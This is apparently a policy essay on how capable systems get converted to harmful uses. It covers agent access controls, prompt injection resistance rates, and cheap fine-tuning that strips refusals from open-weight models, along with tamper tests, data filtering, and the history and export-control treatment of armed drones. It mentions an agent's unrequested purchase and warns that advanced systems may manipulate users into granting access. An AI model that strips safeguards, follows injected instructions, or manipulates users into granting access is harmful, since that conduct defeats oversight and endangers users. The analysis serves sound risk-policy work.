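A provider can restrict what a hosted model can access and do without making it less skilled. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it restricted the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets, blocked some websites, and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract private information from it. If the agent was logged in to an email or bank account, it paused when the user became inactive or left the conversation.

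Other controls depend on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it bought anything or sent an email. In tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked in every test that involved completing a financial transaction. But Operator, which OpenAI had also trained to ask, still made its unrequested purchase.

Such training is less dependable when somebody is trying to defeat it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an agent will follow them. When OpenAI tested the model without the product's outer protections, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75% for the version of Operator built on o3. The newer agent had more tools and was somewhat more vulnerable to these attacks, so it depended more on the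 limits outside the model. OpenAI said it might revisit several of those limits after launch.

A provider decides which connectors to offer and limits what each can do, but users generally choose which accounts to connect. When a connection took a programmer a week to build, somebody had to decide it was worth the effort. A free, standard connector takes a few clicks, and the user may not know what an agent could do with access to both their email and their files. An employer can review these choices for work accounts, but usually nobody reviews them for personal accounts.

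Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. Users could also do this without being manipulated, simply for convenience, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission is annoying and the quickest remedy is to grant every permission at once.

With an open-weight model, only the owner of the outside account or machine can refuse the connection. A bank can block a login that it recognises as an agent's, but it may be unable to distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer.

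## Fine-tuning of downloadable models

Fine-tuning produces new weights that people can copy and share, while scaffolding and tools don't change a model's weights.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it costs

A model is first trained to predict an enormous amount of text, from which it learns language, many facts and how to write programs. The examples used in fine-tuning only have to change how the model uses what it has learned, or fill a particular gap.

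The computation needed for training, in FLOP, is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Fine-tuning leaves P alone and shrinks D. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give figures for both stages with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned on 305 million. By the formula, the training took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and the fine-tuning 1.3 × 10¹⁹, or 1,800 times less. A legal threshold that counted only the computation spent on a modification would have to be very low to catch this.

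The saving in chip time was smaller but still large. Training took about 15,600 chip-hours on H100s, while fine-tuning took 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two slightly newer chips). At $4.50 per chip-hour, about the rate in Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment, training would cost about $70,000 and fine-tuning about $150.

The training examples can cost far more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues used about 24,000 biology papers from an existing research collection, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on their datasets and the accompanying tests. The collection was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble because it takes rarer expertise.

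A model's size also affects who can fine-tune it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, point out in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. At first, mainly well-resourced groups can therefore modify them, but any of these groups can publish its version for everyone else.

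### Teaching a skill and weakening a refusal

Fine-tuning can give a model a new ability or weaken its refusal to use one it already has. Developers usually train a model to decline dangerous requests only after it has acquired most of its knowledge. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, this safety training is often a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Further training can weaken refusals by accident as well as on purpose. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found that safeguards could be weakened in all 21 open-weight models they tested and that current defences largely failed.

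An open-weight model's refusal rate is poor evidence of how dangerous the model could become. A missing skill is a better barrier, because teaching it to the model takes good examples and usually an expert who can recognise them. Before releasing weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do if it never refused, and how much capability a skilled group could add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

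Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. OpenAI had in mind an adversary with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

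OpenAI researchers trained one version of the open-weight model gpt-oss to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking problems using a terminal. They then compared both versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" capability level in both areas, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

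Fine-tuning for hacking achieved very little. Scores on professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. It typically failed because it mismanaged time, misused tools or gave up too early.

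The two results differ because most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped with hacking, since the model had never refused those tests and seldom found anything useful online. Even with OpenAI's own training methods, the experiment added little new skill. Wei and colleagues improved a different open-weight model by fine-tuning it on 33 solved hacking problems, but OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools. An add-on improves a model less when the developer has done similar work before release, as with the GPT-4 agents of 2024.

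According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. A comparison with existing open-weight models suggested that the release would add little to their biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

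The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, but Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple scaffolds, so a determined group might get more out of gpt-oss. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

Another weakness of comparing a release with what is already available is that a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can eventually reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

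Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Concordia AI and Z.AI now say that developers should treat worst-case testing with fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Weakening a model's refusals cannot expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, one on all the available text and others on text without certain biology. Their software searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms. The strict version discarded any document containing at least two of them, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked those documents and kept the harmless ones. Even with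 this check used throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology, after removing questions that models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%, while guessing would get 25%. In a harder format that did not show the options together, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 24%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed the model's general knowledge.

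The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject (each step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that those defences have withstood at most several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $150 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody equipped to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and that getting good data would be harder. Filtering a model's training data therefore makes conversion harder mainly because the attacker must teach the model a skill instead of weakening a refusal.

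Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop anyone from supplying the missing information when they use the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. A defence that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics helped against this, but no tested combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

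O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it directly, which limits the model's uplift. I find this only partly reassuring, because much of ChatGPT agent's improvement in biology came from finding and combining published sources, which is hard work for a novice.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that training data can be filtered more precisely by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

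The protection also outlasted that of a leading *unlearning* method, which trains a finished model to forget. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text with the best filter as with unlearning. Filtering worked better on larger models, but those models also recovered with less retraining relative to their original training.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the one result from a large model is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, so this result doesn't show that the more thorough filters would fail in large models.

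Hacking may be harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even in biology, filtering takes knowledge away from legitimate users too.

### Why a release is permanent

Users can run published weights on their own hardware without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot change or withdraw their copies. Any filter supplied with the model is a separate program that users can leave out, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because a business can build on an open-weight model knowing that no provider will change or withdraw it.

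A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, a step it cannot reverse. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access while still hosting the model, and published the weights last, so it could have stopped at any stage before publication.

Keeping a strong model private doesn't keep its abilities private for long, because other developers catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. In a longer attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven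 months earlier. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Estimates of the lag across all abilities have also fallen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates 4 to 8 months.

AISI's hacking estimate is not a forecast, and open-weight developers may take longer to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made some of the largest advances AISI had seen in April 2026. Still, the estimated lag makes tests of hosted models a useful early warning. When a hosted model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders should plan on having months, not years, before people can download a model with a similar ability.

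### The case for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, published in November 2026, makes the fullest recent case for openness. Z.AI has a commercial interest in openness, but AISI, which sells no models, lists many of the same benefits.

According to the framework, security teams can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it and respond to an attack without depending on a few providers. *開放權重之爭*, by the pseudonymous blogger knightmare (2026), reports that Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, used an open model from Z.AI to investigate an attack because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. Providers could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders fuller access to hosted models. Attackers can use open models too, and Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that the net effect depends on whether defences improve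 faster than attacks.

Researchers also need weights to study how models work internally and to check developers' claims. The tampering experiments would have been impossible without access to weights. But Hossain and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 8 billion weights, so this argument supports releasing modest models more clearly than releasing the strongest ones.

Competition gives a stronger reason to release leading models. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper rivals that customers can run themselves. AISI estimates that a long hacking test cost about $85 on Anthropic's models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Releasing weights can also help a developer that is short of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped taking new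 subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because customers can also undermine the safeguards of hosted models through the fine-tuning services that many providers offer. This is a good reason to regulate those services, but they differ from open weights because the provider still controls the resulting model, even if it fails to recognise harmful training examples.

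The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that an ability tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one, and that developers should hold back models that cross certain lines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, does not oppose all open weights, according to knightmare, and worries mainly about models with advanced hacking, biological or military abilities. The two sides disagree mainly over how capable a model can be before its developer should keep the weights private.

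## How drones came to be armed

People armed reconnaissance drones long before they gave language models web browsers, so drones offer a longer record of how a conversion happens, how quickly others copy it and when rules follow. The record runs from a military aircraft in 2000 to racing drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

### The Predator

The US Department of Defense first bought the Predator in 1994, as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) presents documents on its history collected by the journalist Richard Whittle. The 1993 specification was for a drone that could fly 500 miles from its launch point, stay over a target for at least 24 hours, carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors and send back pictures while its crew flew it by satellite. It did not mention weapons, but an aircraft that could do all this already had most of what an armed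 drone needs.

During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, Predator drones helped find mobile targets that allied pilots then had trouble hitting. General John Jumper had the Air Force try fitting the drone with a laser to mark targets. Jumper, by then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, announced on May 1, 2000, that the Predator would carry missiles itself.

American forces had tried to arm drones several times since the First World War. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, the Air Force fired a guided missile from a converted target drone in 1971, but never used the combination in combat. By 2000 the Army had a suitable missile, the Hellfire. It weighed 98 pounds, could destroy a tank and steered itself towards a laser spot. Helicopters had fired it in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army had more than 11,000 in stock.

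In June 2000 Air Force staff told Jumper that they could fit the Hellfire to the Predator for as little as $485,000. The main technical doubt was what launching a missile would do to such a light aircraft. Three weeks later the staff offered him a nine-month plan for $1.3 million and a riskier twelve-week plan for $1.5 million. Jumper ordered both and allotted $3 million. In July 2001 the Air Force moved another $2.275 million to the project, partly to modify two more aircraft, which brought the total to about eleven times the first estimate.

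That was still very little by military standards. The Army had earlier spent $1.2 billion on Aquila, a drone that was meant to direct artillery but never flew properly. But arming the Predator was cheap only because the government had already paid for the drone, the missile and the satellite link. A private buyer could not have got a Hellfire at any reasonable price.

### Did a missile turn the Predator into a cruise missile?

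Jumper's plan soon ran into the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1987. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

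The treaty defined a banned cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight and delivers weapons. The Predator had wings, an engine, no crew on board and more than enough range, so from its first flight it arguably met every part of the definition except delivering weapons. Mounting a Hellfire missile under its wing would add that. In 2000 the State Department's general counsel took the view that an armed Predator would be a banned cruise missile.

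Under the treaty, once a country had tested a cruise missile for delivering weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. If the Predator was a cruise missile, a single armed test could have brought the whole reconnaissance fleet under the ban. Jumper urged the Air Force's chief of staff not to let the opinion stand.

According to Whittle, the government cleared the project after Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff intervened. Clarke had been a State Department official when the treaty was negotiated. He pointed out that a cruise missile by definition had a warhead, and the Predator was a platform with no warhead, designed to release its weapons, fly home and land on its landing gear. The warhead was in the Hellfire, which flew only a few miles, far less than the ranges the treaty covered.

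The US Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A*, dated December 21, 2000, cleared the Air Force's weapons test plans as officials had described them to the treaty reviewers. Any change that might raise a treaty concern, such as basing armed drones in Europe, needed another review. The government withheld its written legal reasoning.

Clarke's argument depends on the aircraft's design and hardly at all on what it could do once armed. A crew could destroy a target hundreds of kilometres away with either a cruise missile or an armed Predator. The practical differences were large in 2000, because the Predator was slow, easy to shoot down and armed with small anti-tank missiles. But the same argument would also apply to a fast drone with heavy bombs, provided it was designed to come back.

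Russia never accepted the distinction. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has objected since 2001 that heavy armed drones fully meet the treaty's definition. In a 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), the State Department replied that the word "missile" applied only to one-way systems. The definition doesn't mention whether the vehicle returns, so the American reading depends on the ordinary meaning of "missile". The two governments had not settled the question when the treaty lapsed in August 2019.

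Armed Predators went into action over Afghanistan in the autumn of 2001, about 17 months after Jumper's announcement. In *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Gormley and Speier (2003) warned that other countries or terrorist groups might now convert their own unarmed drones. They cited a count of more than 600 types of drone, made in at least 40 countries. Nearly 80% of these types could fly more than 300 kilometres one way.

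### An export version that buyers could not arm

General Atomics, which makes the Predator, developed the Predator XP for countries that the United States would not supply with armed drones. The XP has no hardpoints, the reinforced places on a wing where weapons attach. The Express Tribune reported in 2013 that the company had promised to engineer it so that weapons could not be added. In February 2013, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose requests for armed drones Washington had refused, agreed to buy Predators for about $197 million. The XP first flew in June 2014, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Executes First Flight of Predator XP* (2014), and the company had confirmed delivery to the UAE by February 2017.

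The design seems to have worked, since there is no well-known case of anyone arming an XP. But the UAE got armed drones from China. In RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019), Jack Watling, a land-warfare expert at the London institute, says the UAE began buying them after the American refusal. According to AIN's *STOL Predator/Sky Guardian Variant Attracts Emirati Interest* (2023), it had to fly its Chinese Wing Loong IIs together with its Predator XPs, because the XP's sensors were far better. An unmodified XP could thus help an armed drone.

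CSIS's *UN Panel Finds Chinese Missiles, UAVs in Libya* describes a UN investigation of missile strikes near Tripoli in April 2019. The strikes probably involved a Wing Loong drone, and the investigators were also looking into the UAE's possible role. In November 2020 the State Department approved a possible sale of 18 larger, weapons-ready drones to the UAE, then suspended it in 2021 over an Emirati telecoms deal with the Chinese company Huawei. The UAE received armed Turkish drones in 2022.

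A maker can therefore prevent a particular conversion, at least on a large aircraft sold in small numbers to governments. But this does little to stop a buyer from getting armed drones if another seller offers them, and the buyer could still use the unarmed aircraft to find targets for other weapons.

### The Islamic State's drones

People could buy small consumer drones without government approval. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) traces terrorists' interest in drones to 1993, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-control helicopter for spreading sarin, a nerve agent. The sect never used the helicopter in an attack. In August 2016 the Lebanese group Hezbollah reportedly dropped two small bombs in Syria from what was probably a modified commercial drone. Rassler noted that terrorists' drones had not yet changed the course of any conflict, and judged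 that an attack with a single remote-controlled drone would have low to moderate consequences, but warned that an attack with a group of drones would be more serious.

The Islamic State, which then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, soon tested that judgement. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the group's first killings by drone to October 2016, when explosives hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month with small drones. The head of US Special Operations Command said that the Iraqi advance almost stopped during one 24-hour period early that year, when 70 drones were in the air. The Americans controlled the skies above the drones, but at the time they could respond to them only with small arms.

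The attacks killed a little over a dozen people in all, according to military officials, and injured many more. In February 2017, a surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day with wounds from drone attacks. Residents said they had to check the sky whenever they left home.

The added parts were cheap and simple enough for a capable high-school student to assemble. Papers that the group left in Mosul recorded spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon started a $700 million programme to counter the threat. The American programme was also meant to work against other countries' drones, so the two sums are not strictly comparable.

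Rassler gives three main reasons the build-up was so fast. The group kept its designs simple and used whatever munitions it had. It bought drones and parts through several networks abroad. It also ran production centrally, with standard forms and quality checks, in workshops on territory it controlled. The build-up was less sudden than it looked from outside, because the group's mission forms from 2015 already had checkboxes for "bombing" and "explosive plane".

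Rassler counts purchases by the Islamic State from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Seven of the companies sold finished drones, nine of which investigators later recovered and traced. The other nine companies, in the United States and Canada, were sources in 2014 and 2015 for drone and rocket parts and for counter-surveillance equipment, which the group probably wanted for defending itself against American drones. The total therefore shows how easily the group could buy abroad, but not how many companies supplied its bomber drones.

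The purchases in the second set appear to have been legal, though some were odd. On March 24, 2015, one buyer placed the same order for drone parts twelve times with a single company, totaling more than $16,000. The parts were to be sent to a Turkish town an hour's drive from a border crossing that the Islamic State held. The group also bought a drone through an Indian website in August 2016. It appears to have been activated in Britain that November, and it soon turned up in Iraq.

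By September 2017, reported sightings of the group's drones had fallen to seven for the month. That summer, American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for the drones. The group had also lost Mosul, and its opponents had received more equipment for disabling drones. US commanders credited the air strikes with the decline, at least in the short term, but because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed.

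Police action against suppliers probably mattered less. A strike had killed one of the main buyers in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh had arrested several associates, but the bombing campaign still began nearly a year later. Spanish police did not arrest the buyer's brother, who had carried on the work, until late September 2017, after most of the decline.

Others had copied the method by then. Iraqi forces were dropping munitions from their own small drones by April 2017. That October, Mexican police arrested four men who had a rifle and a drone carrying an explosive, in a city where several drug gangs were competing for control.

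### Small drones in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used consumer drones to watch each other and then to drop grenades. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, suspended business in both countries that April, but soldiers and volunteers kept getting its drones through other countries.

A second type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, soon became more important. Hobbyists had developed it for racing, with a camera that lets the pilot see from the drone's position. In the war, most FPV drones carry an explosive and fly into the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and in March 2025 it announced plans to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias, or roughly $600 each. The $485,000 that the Air Force first expected to spend on fitting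 Hellfires to the Predator would buy about 800 of them, ignoring inflation.

Watling and a RUSI colleague estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, but that small drones still accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. An army can afford to lose most of its drones when each costs $600, much as an attacker with a cheap AI agent can afford many failed attempts.

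Conversion has also largely disappeared as a separate step. In 2022 soldiers bought camera drones and armed them. By 2024 Ukrainian manufacturers supplied almost all the drones the ministry bought, and built many of them for combat from ordinary electronic parts. A rule about altering finished consumer drones would not cover these drones, and controls on the parts would also affect hobbyists, farmers and film crews.

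### Bans, locks and a pledge

The main American rule on armed civilian drones, Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law, prohibits operating a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without specific authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives the penalty as up to $25,000 for each violation. A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. The FAA's examples include fireworks and flamethrowers as well as guns and bombs.

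This is a clear deployment-based trigger. It doesn't affect ordinary owners, and it lets the FAA fine somebody for flying an armed drone even if nobody has been hurt. A fine will discourage a hobbyist who wants to film a stunt, but it will do little to deter somebody planning a murder, who already faces a far worse penalty. The ban also applies only once the drone flies. The US Department of Justice's *Crime-Free and Secure Skies Act of 2022* (2022), a draft bill, would have set an earlier trigger by making it a crime to arm a drone, or to possess or transfer an armed one.

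Makers can act earlier because they write the software. Fortune (2015) described how DJI's software compared a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas and blocked it from entering them. In 2017 DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones. It also required owners to activate their drones through its website. If they didn't, DJI's software cut off the live picture and kept the drone within 50 metres. This gave the company some control after the sale, similar to the control a provider has over a hosted model.

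The lock depended only on a drone's location, so it treated armed and unarmed drones alike. A no-fly zone over a battlefield could ground the Iraqi army's drones along with the Islamic State's. The Islamic State reportedly found ways around an earlier zone over Mosul, though Rassler is unsure whether these methods worked. The group also built some of its own drones, which did not run DJI's software.

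DJI has since removed most of these restrictions for ordinary users. The change began in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024, according to Newsshooter. In the United States, DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warning zones based on FAA maps, starting January 13, 2025 (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see a warning where the software would once have blocked the flight. The company says the system was always educational and never a means of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with how it worked in 2015. A manufacturer can remove a voluntary restriction whenever it wants, and has a reason to do so if customers find it a nuisance.

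Robot makers have relied on a pledge to keep their robots from being armed. In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an army trade fair. A year later Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible, and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The pledge applies only to the companies that signed it, not to buyers who resell a robot or fit a weapon to it in private.

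### How long the rules took

| Base system | Available from | First armed use | Rule or pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 1994 | Autumn 2001, about 7 years later | Treaty signed in 1987; officials cleared the armed version in December 2000, before its first use |
| Consumer quadcopters | 2013, when DJI launched its Phantom | August 2016, about 3½ years later | US ban on armed civilian drones in October 2018, about 2 years after first use |
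| Four-legged robots | 2020, when Boston Dynamics put its Spot on general sale | Public display with a rifle in October 2021, about a year later | Makers' pledge in October 2022, a year after the display |

Of the three cases, only the Predator went through a legal review before anyone used it as a weapon. One government owned both the drone and the missile, and a treaty already in force gave its lawyers a reason to review the combination, whereas people could arm consumer drones without asking permission. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and one of them was a display at a trade fair rather than an attack.

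These intervals would probably be shorter for AI models, because arming drones required shipped parts and workshops, while someone can download a model and fine-tune it at home. In 2015 Turkish authorities stopped a package of rocket electronics on its way to the Islamic State's buyer and returned it to the seller. An American or Canadian company cancelled another order because the delivery address didn't match the one on the payment account. Investigators could trace recovered drones by their serial numbers, and aircraft could bomb the workshops.

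Each armed drone is a single weapon, and most fly only once, so Ukraine has to keep buying them by the million. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and still works after an attack.

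## How export control and weapons law classify convertible items

An export official has to classify a drone before the buyer has added anything to it. Governments have made such decisions about drones, rockets, software and gun kits for decades, but they have never settled on a single criterion. Some rules depend on what the item can carry. Others depend on what its designer intended, what plugs into it, which parts it contains, who is buying it, or how long it would take to convert.

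### Payload and range

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, includes every complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, whether or not it is armed. Under the guidelines reprinted in the *Annex Handbook* (MTCR, 2017), members apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever the buyer's purpose, and they do not export factories for making these systems at all.

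A drone that can fly 300 km with a lighter load falls into Category II, where each government decides on exports case by case. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook, explains that this category exists because a nuclear warhead needs a minimum amount of material, which makes it heavy, while chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum.

Payload is everything on board that does not keep the aircraft flying, so 500 kg of cameras on a reconnaissance drone counts the same as 500 kg of bombs. Range is the farthest the aircraft can fly one way on full tanks, at its most economical speed and in still air. Officials disregard the reach of the radio link and any restriction on how the operator may fly, so a maker can't get a large drone out of Category I by fitting a short-range radio.

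Officials also have to consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. Take an imaginary propeller drone that weighs 2,000 kg at take-off, made up of 1,300 kg of aircraft, 300 kg of cameras and 400 kg of fuel. Its maker advertises a range of 2,000 km. For a propeller aircraft, range is roughly

R = K × ln(W₀ / W₁)

where W₀ is the weight at take-off, W₁ is the weight once the fuel is gone, and K depends on the engine, the propeller and the shape of the aircraft. Here W₀ is 2,000 kg and W₁ is 1,600 kg, which makes K about 8,960 km. If the buyer leaves 200 kg of fuel behind and loads 200 kg of something else, W₁ rises to 1,800 kg and the range falls to about 940 km. The drone can now deliver 500 kg to three times the threshold distance. It belongs in Category I, although the brochure promises only 300 kg.

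A smaller drone with the same 300 kg of cameras but only 100 kg of fuel would stay in Category II, because even with empty tanks it could lift no more than 400 kg. In a real case, the official would also have to check that the airframe was strong enough and had room for the extra load.

The MTCR threshold is based on capability and already allows for a foreseeable modification, and engineers can apply it to a design before anyone misuses the product. It also covers machines that nobody intends to arm. For example, a rocket built to put small satellites into orbit may be able to carry more than 500 kg beyond 300 km. The MTCR handbook describes the payload and intended use as the critical differences between such a rocket and a ballistic missile.

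The range and payload thresholds do not cover small drones, however, because quadcopters and racing drones carry too little and fly too short a distance to come near either category. The regime has also exempted manned aircraft from the start, even though a fighter jet can deliver far more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km, so it has never controlled items by capability alone.

### How the United States moved the line

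That exemption became the model for American drone policy. In 2017, the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules for some large drones. The regime decides by consensus, but each government applies the guidelines through its own law, so a government that can't win agreement can reinterpret the text by itself.

On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that the change could apply to the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone. The speed limit had some logic, because it separates most cruise missiles from most other unmanned aircraft. By the handbook's figures, cruise missiles typically fly at just under 900 km/h and most other unmanned aircraft at 360 to 640 km/h. But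 the new policy also let an exporter sell the same drone, with the same payload and range, without having to overcome a presumption of denial.

The Biden administration kept that policy, and in January 2025 it allowed more case-by-case exports of Category I systems to partners with strong export controls. On September 15, 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this would make it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

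Supporters of the changes argue that the original thresholds treat unlike systems the same way. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a defence of the 2020 decision, calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones that meet the definition but pose no threat of nuclear delivery. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, propose separating drones from cruise missiles and perhaps removing drones from the regime entirely. They also say Washington had treated a presumption of denial as outright denial, even for close allies, while other governments never read the text so strictly.

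Critics worried more about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, also doubted the commercial case, telling reporters in 2020 that the market was moving towards smaller drones, which the Category I limits do not cover.

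It is hard to measure how much the thresholds achieved before 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that the regime has been credited with slowing or stopping missile programmes, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes its standards as widely regarded as effective. The record on drones is poorer, because China, which is not a member, has reportedly exported Category I models to buyers that the United States turned down. The conversion of drones into cruise missiles may also be rare. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any country was acquiring drones for that purpose, and cited RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk.

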